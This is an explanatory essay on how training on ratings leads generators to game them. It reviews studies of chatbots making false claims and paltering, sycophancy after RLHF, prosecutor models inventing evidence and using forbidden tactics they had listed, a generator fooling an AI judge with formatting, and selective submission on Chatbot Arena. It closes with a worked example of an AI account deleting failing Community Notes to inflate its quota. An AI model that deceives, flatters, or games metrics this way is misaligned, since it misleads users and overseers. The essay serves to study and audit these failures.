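After comparing immediate with delayed ratings of shopping chatbots, Liang, Hu and colleagues studied how immediate ratings affect truthfulness (*Machine Bullshit*, 2025). They focused on the cheapest of three products and varied what the chatbot knew about it. The product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had a blank in its specifications.

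Before training, the chatbot claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the specifications left it blank and 11.8% of cases where they ruled it out. After training on immediate satisfaction, these shares rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating also rose by 48%, to more than four in five.

The training seems to have changed what the chatbot told customers more than it changed the information the chatbot could draw on. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. After training, its claims to customers correlated much less with these probabilities.

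In the same shopping conversations, unsupported claims rose by 55.6% and paltering by 57.8%. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering also became more harmful. On a scale from −1 to 1, a reply containing it was associated with a loss in customer benefit of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after.

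Language models supplied the satisfaction ratings used in training, and an AI judge labelled the misleading language. When people checked the judge, it matched their majority view 70% to 90% of the time, but they hardly agreed with one another about what counted as misleading (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). The counts of paltering are therefore less reliable than the counts of false claims, which can be checked against the product specifications. Misleading language also increased much less outside the shopping task, by about 4% to 10% on two other sets of questions.

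El and Zou simulated their audiences too. Two language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, and GPT-4o mini played 20 characters who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the models to write messages like those most characters had chosen. In one version, the models also learned to predict the characters' comments on what had appealed to them. Another AI model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

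The gains and harms that El and Zou highlight for sales and elections come from different training runs. For example, they pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The table compares gains and harms from the same run, using the version trained on comments.

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
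|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The trained models had instructions to stay truthful, but one described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most of the increases in false claims are small in absolute terms, however, and such claims became less common in Llama's social media posts even as the posts became more popular.

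Training barely improved the success of Qwen's sales pitches, but the share with false claims rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Pressure to win over customers cannot explain that increase, unless the model was learning tactics that did not work.

In El and Zou's one test with real people, participants compared pairs of Llama's sales pitches and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Its persuasiveness therefore carried over from simulated customers to real people. The test did not examine whether people preferred its pitches because of false claims.

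### When training increases flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. For example, a chatbot might agree with someone who wrongly says that red lentils must soak overnight. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes this more likely.

In the standard form of RLHF, training aims to raise the reward without moving too far from the original generator. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the generator originally agreed with a share p of false claims, its new share is:

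new share = p × w₁ / (p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₀)

Here w₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree, and w₀ is the average over the answers that correct the user. Sycophancy increases only if w₁ is larger than w₀.

Suppose the chatbot agrees about the lentils 30% of the time, and the reward model gives agreement 1 point and correction 0.5. Training raises the rate of agreement to 41% with β at 1, and to 76% with β at 4. If the reward model instead gave the extra half point to corrections, the same strong optimisation would cut agreement to about 5%, so training on ratings does not necessarily make a generator sycophantic. Training also changes a generator less if it seldom agrees with false claims. If it agreed only 1% of the time, training with the original rewards and β at 4 would raise the rate to 7%.

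Average rewards can be a poor guide to what strong optimisation will do. Suppose a generator agrees half the time and corrects the other half. Every correction earns 0.5 points. One in ten agreeing answers charms raters and earns 3 points, while the rest earn nothing. Corrections have the higher average, and agreement falls very slightly when β is 0.2. But when β is 1, agreement rises to 64%, because the few charming answers get much more weight. A payer who tested only gentle optimisation would conclude that the ratings were safe.

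Shapira and colleagues trace the difference in reward to the people who compare answers. If these raters systematically favour answers that confirm what a user believes, the reward model can learn to do the same. In the experiments, the difference in reward between agreeing with users and correcting them predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. This difference often favoured agreement, but not for every question.

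### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

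The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks using any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

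The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced newer data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release generally gave good results, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

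The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the company had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the model had not been trained to win their approval.

### Training a generator to persuade

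The most recent of these experiments rewarded persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used records of 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model playing the prosecutor had three turns to convince another language model playing a juror. The prosecutor was allowed to use only evidence from a fixed list, which made invented evidence easier to spot. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

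Training worked very well by that measure. With jurors who began at 10%, the smaller of two prosecutors raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. It also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. Trained prosecutors misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on jurors to change their minds. The models also made up more facts when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

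Invented evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in the juror's view, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Not all of the invention was deliberate deception. When the researchers asked the models whether their own invented claims were true, later versions said more of them were true than earlier versions did.

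Wei and colleagues then tried to make the training safer. Telling the prosecutor which tactics were acceptable and showing it examples of honest persuasion both helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Some models listed the forbidden tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway. Models trained to recognise invented evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

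Adding a penalty to the reward was much more effective. The researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each type of forbidden tactic used in a trial, so using one type cancelled the benefit of raising the juror's probability by 30 percentage points. Combining the penalty with guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model worked best, reducing forbidden tactics by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger one. Both still became more persuasive, by 31% and 49%, but much less so than without the penalty.

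These reductions may be somewhat overstated, because the AI model that identified forbidden tactics for the penalty also measured the results. Training could have taught the prosecutor to use tactics this model missed. The same model also played the juror, so the experiment cannot show how many of the inventions real jurors would have believed.

### Studies that found little or no increase

Not every test finds that preference training makes models less honest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests by pretending to help and giving deliberately wrong answers instead of refusing. The researchers compared versions of two model families from before and after preference training. The earlier versions gave slightly more fake answers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

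That result is evidence against the idea that preference training produces every kind of dishonesty. It is less relevant to paying for ratings, because the test gave models an explicit choice between refusing, helping and faking, and raters comparing ordinary answers have little reason to reward fake help with a harmful request. The analysis of sycophancy suggests that results differ because training increases a fault only when outputs with that fault earn more reward than outputs without it. A payer therefore has to check each fault separately. False claims in Llama's social media posts may be a fault that the audience did not reward, since the posts became more popular while containing fewer of them.

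## Limiting exploitation and checking for it

A developer who trains a generator on ratings can limit how far it moves from the version whose output people rated. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

training reward = reward model's score − penalty strength × KL divergence

In their work on overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure change. The penalty keeps the generator's output close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where it predicts ratings most reliably.

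Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this by training language models on school maths problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In one version, a program checked the final answers. In the other, a small language model compared each solution with the correct answer and scored it from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems that the larger of two generators then solved.

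| Limit on training | Rewarded by the AI judge | Rewarded by the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No limit | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without the KL penalty, the generator trained on the judge's scores almost stopped solving problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw a model fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The penalty prevented the collapse, but when the reward was sound, as with the exact check, it cut the smaller generator's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. Some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with exact checks.

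Gradient regularisation steers training towards solutions where a small change to the generator barely changes the reward. The idea is that exploits are often narrow, such as a particular string of brackets that a judge mistakenly rewards. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail if the reward is wrong across a wide range of outputs. It may offer little protection, for example, if raters prefer confident recipes of every kind.

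*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly criticizes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. A payer also cannot impose such limits on producers who train their own generators, and a producer who stops training early may earn less than one who doesn't.

### More judges and fresh ratings

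Averaging several reward models makes exploitation harder, because an output has to exploit errors in more than one of them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that averaging reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Averaging worked better when the models' training differed from the start than when it differed only in the last stage.

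Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for what shared errors cost. If J judges are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In their tests, four AI judges gave about as much information as 1.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation between judges of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

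They also had panels choose among 32 answers that a weak generator gave to each maths problem. Panels of five picked a correct answer for 10% of problems, although about 37% of problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. On average, panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points.

Agreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives confident recipes an extra point, the scores look the same as if confident recipes were actually a point better. Only an outside reference can distinguish shared bias from a real difference in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a case in which, as training continued against a group of AI evaluators, accuracy improved at first and then fell while the group's reward kept rising.

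A developer can also keep the reward model up to date. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies RLHF in repeated rounds, with new preferences each time. If the generator has started writing 2,000-word recipes, raters in the next round can reject them, and the new reward model can learn from that. But at the recipe site's rates, a round of 2,000 comparisons of four minutes each would cost about $2,300.

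New human ratings correct a reward model that predicts people's ratings badly, but they do not help when the generator misleads the raters, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The study of repeated RLHF could not test for this because it used a large reward model in place of human raters.

### Keeping the paid rating out of training

Another approach is to leave a measure of quality out of training and use it only as a check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses an analogy to explain how this differs from training on the measure. Someone who asks passers-by to translate a phrase into French will probably find a French speaker. If they instead offer £1,000,000 to the first person who can say the phrase, a passer-by who speaks no French may look it up with ChatGPT.

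A payment rule is much like Bob's poster, because producers can train on whatever content earned money, even if the payer doesn't train its own models on the ratings.

Suppose a producer's generator writes 1,000 recipes, of which 100 are good. Raters approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so the site pays for 90 of each. The producer then retrains the generator to imitate those 180 recipes. Suppose half of its next 1,000 recipes are good, and raters still approve 90% of those. The bad ones now resemble those that fooled raters before, so 60% of them pass. The site pays for 750 recipes, 300 of them bad. The producer has improved the recipes, but raters now approve bad ones six times as often. If bad recipes eventually pass as often as good ones, imitating the paid recipes will bring no further improvement.

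The paid rating therefore does not stay independent for long. The payer needs another measure that producers rarely see, such as reference ratings from an audit. Even that measure reveals some information to producers if it affects their pay. Telling a producer once a year that 12% of its recipes failed reveals little, but publishing the verdict on each recipe would give producers a new training set.

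Holding a measure back also means giving up the chance that training on it might have improved the generator. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better used in training and others kept in reserve, because what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure. A reserved test also has to be fairly good. The original post acknowledges that if only 1% of models are sound and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound.

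### Giving raters AI help

More accurate raters would leave generators fewer rating errors to exploit. AI can help raters find mistakes, but they risk deferring to it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that AI help can raise raters' average accuracy while making them worse on the items the AI gets wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the most common verdict, using the share of attempts that agree as its confidence. The team tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models that careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate.

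Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority of several raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The team then varied how much of the fact-checker's report people saw when they judged the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing reports, as in a debate, made no detectable difference either way, perhaps because people ignored them.

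With evidence as the only help for raters, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with more experienced raters working without help. By then the evidence no longer helped, and the full report with a confidence score made raters less accurate.

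*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that gives more reason for caution. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether statements were true and whether an AI agent's plans were safe. One form of help offered three possible answers with reasons. The other split the question into smaller parts and suggested answers to most of them.

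| Majority of three raters | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with three possible answers. On questions that Google's Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with smaller parts. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove that the help caused these changes, but the pattern matches the over-reliance in DeepMind's experiments.

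Letting people choose from a list of answers did not solve the problem. On two of the eight sets of questions, they picked the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time when the list included it but the AI preferred a wrong one. They didn't know which answer the AI preferred, so they were not simply following its ranking.

Combining people and AI also worked less well than at DeepMind. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 combinations of data, models and confidence measures, using confidence to choose between the raters and the AI was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using the better of the two alone. DeepMind's method worked because its fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to when the fact-checker was wrong.

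Written critiques have had mixed results too. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding flaws, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A payer who offers AI help should therefore start by giving raters evidence they can check themselves, and regularly measure the raters' accuracy on items the AI gets wrong.

### Using AI models as judges

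A payer may still need human raters even if the AI fact-checker is more accurate than most of them. AI judges are cheap and can rate every item, but the maths experiment shows that a generator can learn to fool a judge even when the judge has the correct answer. A judge that is accurate on ordinary items may therefore be less accurate on items that a generator has optimised.

An AI judge can also agree with people overall while missing particular faults. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (AAAI 2026), Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images overall and on six qualities, including style and anatomy. The researchers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with GPT-4o's and 0.50 with those of PickScore, a small model trained on human preferences. Parthasarathy and colleagues call this good alignment, but it leaves at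 least three-quarters of the variation unexplained, some of which is disagreement among people.

They then tested individual qualities with simpler images. In one test, the judge had to say whether a computer-generated human body was in a possible pose. Humans were right 78.2% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.0%, about the same as guessing. The models often rejected normal poses such as running or kicking a ball. Even a model trained for this task reached only 57.6%.

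These general-purpose models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. But if any judge cannot recognise an impossible body, training a generator on its scores does not reward drawing bodies correctly, however well the judge predicts overall ratings. A payer should therefore test an AI judge separately on each fault that matters.

When the aim is to please people, a payer must also decide whose opinion counts. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, though that information may be hard to get from them. A commenter called Charlie replied that people's answers depend on context and framing, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee would decide. Even if Charlie is right, a payer would need to check those predictions against some real decisions.

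### An audit for gaming

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained system against human judgements that played no part in its training. A payer can do the same for a whole scheme:

1. Draw a random sample of approved items from each period, after their scores are final. A smaller sample of rejected items will show how much good work the raters turn away.
2. Have an expert judge each item without seeing its score, its producer or its date.
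3. Mix in some items from earlier audits, to check whether the expert's standards have changed.
4. Compare scores with reference ratings for each period and each large producer. Scores that rise while reference ratings stay flat point to gaming.

Suppose the recipe site wants to know whether the share of approved recipes that are actually bad has risen from 5% to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of recipes to audit in each period is about:

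n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 431. The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detection.

Suppose the site rounds up to 440 recipes per audit and finds 22 bad ones in the spring and 44 in the autumn. The rise is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.1375 / 440), or 1.77 points. The 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.77, or 1.5 to 8.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the site had audited only 100 recipes each time and found 5 and then 10 bad ones, the interval would run from −2.3 to 12.3 points, and the site could not rule out that the rate of bad recipes had stayed the same.

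At $50 per soup, a cook would charge $22,000 for 440. That is a lot for a small site, but the sample does not have to grow with the number of recipes, so a site that approves 100,000 recipes in each period would pay 22 cents per recipe.

Checking every producer this thoroughly would cost far more, so the site could audit only 20 recipes from each and flag any producer with four or more bad ones. A producer whose true rate of bad recipes is 5% has about a 1.6% chance of being flagged by chance. Among 1,000 such producers, the site would wrongly flag about 16, so it should draw a second sample before penalising anyone. Working out the fines and audit rates needed to deter junk requires a separate calculation.

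The expert will make mistakes too. Suppose the cook catches 90% of bad recipes and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones. A true rise in the share of bad recipes from 5% to 10% would then appear as a rise from 7.4% to 11.7%. Both figures are too high, but most of the change is still visible. A more serious problem is that if the same things fool both the expert and the raters, the audit will miss the gaming.

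AI judges may be poor substitutes for the expert. Afrin and Shihab used two AI judges from different model families as references, and the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended requests. The payer's conclusions about open-ended content could therefore depend on which AI judge it chose.

Surge AI, which sells human ratings, reviewed 500 Chatbot Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are unreliable. The figure also cannot show who was right, because two careful groups may disagree often if they value different things.

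Two other patterns can tell a payer where to look before it has enough reference ratings:

- Many items share the same structure or phrases. Surge AI gives the example of a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis.
- Scores bunch just above a payment threshold. With five raters, average scores move in steps of 0.2. If 400 recipes score 3.8 and 1,600 score 4.0, producers may be adding fake ratings or resubmitting recipes that narrowly failed.

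Both signs have innocent explanations. Recipes share a format, and a threshold gives honest producers a reason to stop improving once they reach it. These signs therefore justify auditing an item but not punishing its producer.

Developers can also watch for signs of exploitation while training a generator, though a payer who sees only the finished items cannot. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the training updates rose sharply as their model began to fool the judge. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes another warning measure that developers could use to stop training early.

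### Selective submission on Chatbot Arena

A producer can also raise its score by submitting many versions and keeping only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena leading up to its Llama 4 release. The site did not require companies to publish the scores of every model they tested.

This inflates scores even if the versions are equally good. Suppose ten identical models each get a score with the same standard error. Each score has a 0.933 chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors too high, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.50. The best score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard errors too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high. That average rises to about 2.0 for 27 models and about 2.25 for 50.

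Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If that margin is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and submitting ten identical copies and keeping the best score would raise the result by about 17 points on average.

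The paper's simulations suggest a larger effect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for it, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers object that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. The organisers estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That fits the same arithmetic if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible with so many votes.

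Much of the dispute is about what counts as bias. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers argue that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between models, and that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job. They are right that choosing a better model is not cheating, but it still favours companies that can test more versions. The score is also useful only if the public gets the model that received it.

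The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test many models privately. LMArena replies that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any company may submit several models if there is capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, as they disclose. LMArena's first public answer stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it avoided the question of companies testing dozens of models and releasing the one that did best.

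Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many models a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes. The new votes are free of the selection bias, but if the old votes still count, the new ones only dilute the bias. Adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones would halve it.

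On leaderboards where every model answers the same questions, related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so testing many of them and reporting only the best benefits less from luck than doing the same with independent models. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions can require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden selection.

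The recipe site is more exposed, because luck affects a score based on five ratings much more than one based on thousands of votes. With a typical error of one star per rating, the highest-scoring of ten versions that all deserve a 3 would score about 3.7 on average and earn $1.38. Before paying, the site could show the winning version to five new raters and discard its old ratings. That would cost $2.86 and remove the bias caused by picking the highest score.

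## A live test: AI writers on X's Community Notes

Since 2 September 2025, X has let AI accounts write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. Only people can rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, and an AI account whose notes do well may submit more of them. X does not pay note writers, so the reward is wider reach and a larger quota. Otherwise the programme closely resembles payment by rating, because people's judgements of each note determine how much an account can publish.

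Every note ends up shown, marked unhelpful, or left undecided. A note generally needs about ten ratings before X can show it, and about five before X can mark it unhelpful. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found that 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were undecided over a seven-month period.

### The proposal to train on community ratings

Li and colleagues described a system like this in 2025. They argued that people trust Community Notes because of who rates the notes, not who writes them, so language models could write notes as long as only people rated them. They also proposed using the ratings to train the models, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback.

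The method adapts RLHF by training a reward model to predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The developer combines these predictions into the score that Community Notes' bridging formula would give, then trains the generator to write drafts with high predicted scores. In the earlier example of two camps, a note with 70% predicted approval in each camp earns a higher reward than one with 95% in one camp and 5% in the other.

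Li and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the risks of bland notes and of persuasive notes that are wrong. To avoid blandness, a developer could also reward drafts that try a new style or line of research. Persuasive errors are hard to catch because a capable model can assemble what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim, so a rater who sees that a note cites sources may learn little about whether it is true. To address this, they suggested having one AI system attack a note and another defend it while the rater judges. However, Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments found no detectable benefit from showing raters two opposing reports.

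They also foresaw that AI notes could overwhelm the raters and discourage human writers. X's rules for AI accounts are largely meant to protect raters' time.

### How an AI account earns its quota

The most detailed description of the rules comes from Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Before a new account can publish notes for rating, X automatically checks the 50 it has submitted most recently:

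- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier must find that at least 98% are free of harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without giving an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

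None of these checks measures whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those remained active.

After that, an account's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes marked unhelpful) / all counted notes

X calculates the hit rate over the account's last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for covering posts that few people see.

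| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises linearly between these points, but it cannot exceed five times the account's average daily output over the past 30 days. If three of an account's last five decided notes were rated unhelpful, it may submit only five notes a day. The limit drops to two a day if eight of the last ten were rated unhelpful.

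Under these rules, a small improvement in hit rate greatly increases a writer's reach. A writer with no unhelpful notes can submit 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10%, and X shows about five of them. At 20% it can submit 500, and X shows about 100, or 20 times as many. Most people fall short of this standard. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, X shows 10.4% and marks 9.0% unhelpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI account with that record would be allowed to submit about five notes a day, the minimum.

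A good record also gives an account more posts to choose from. X gives AI writers lists of posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or doing something similar, such as asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. The smallest list has about 430 posts a day, the ones users most want corrected. The largest has about 24,400, and a single user's question can be enough to put a post on it. To use the largest list, an account needs a hit rate of at least 5% and, over the past 90 days, at least 100 more shown notes than unhelpful ones.

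### The largest AI writer

Miller and colleagues also describe the Community Writer, the most productive of these AI writers. All six researchers work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X, so the same team runs the programme, operates its largest participant and evaluates the results. It must follow the same entry rules and quotas as its competitors, and the company has published the Community Writer's code.

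The writer works in four stages:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to get a note that X shows, using such features as the post's text, its author's history and how much attention it is getting. On the largest list, only 17% of posts pass.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. One is a standard version, and the other has had extra training on Community Notes data so that it writes notes people will find helpful. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
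3. Several models filter the drafts. One predicts whether raters will approve, and another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. A third checks screenshots of the post against screenshots of the cited sources, for example to confirm that an old photograph really is the one in the post.
4. After submission, a further model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

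The extra training is close to what Li and colleagues had proposed, although it is unclear from the description whether it used simulated raters to calculate a bridging score. Other developers may not be able to copy it, because X forbids them from training foundation or frontier models on its content.

Nearly every stage selects for raters' approval. The screenshot filter is the main exception, and the two Grok models can also decline to write a note if they find too little evidence. Choosing the best of three drafts selects only weakly for a high ClaimOpinion score, but the training, the other filters and the deletions all strengthen the selection for approval.

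Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using 22% of all ratings. That is nearly four times as many shown notes per rating as all other writers combined. Its notes also received 55% of all views of shown notes, which the team attributes to its speed. When it and another writer both covered a post, it submitted the first surviving note 60% of the time.

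The number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. AI probably caused most of this growth, because Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that the number of people writing notes was mostly falling in 2025. But AI notes may also have replaced some human work. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of shown notes in September 2026, everyone else was producing about 11% fewer than before the launch.

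In June, 42% of posts with a shown note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. People may also have given up writing notes, or never have noticed the post. Indicator reported that 44% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2024 were still active six months later, down from 63% of those who started in the first half of 2023. People whose first note narrowly qualified to be shown were 5% more likely to write another than those whose note narrowly missed. If AI notes take up raters' time, fewer newcomers will get the encouragement of having their first note shown.

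The quota limits each account, but a developer can run several. The Community Writer submitted notes about 40,000 times in the 28 days, or 1,430 times a day, almost three times the limit for one account. About 9% of these submissions succeeded. That hit rate would give an account a quota of about 43 notes a day, so the writer's larger quotas probably depend on the 14-day calculation, which leaves out undecided notes with few ratings.

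### Deleting notes before they fail

Suppose an AI account has written 100 notes in the past two weeks. X has shown 15 and marked 10 unhelpful. The other 75 have at least 10 ratings each but no verdict. The hit rate is (15 − 10) / 100, or 5%, so the account may submit 15 notes a day.

Now suppose the account had noticed early that the ten notes were doing badly and had deleted them before X marked them unhelpful. Deleted notes still count towards the total, so the hit rate is 15 / 100, or 15%. The quota rises to 200, even though the public sees the same 15 notes as before.

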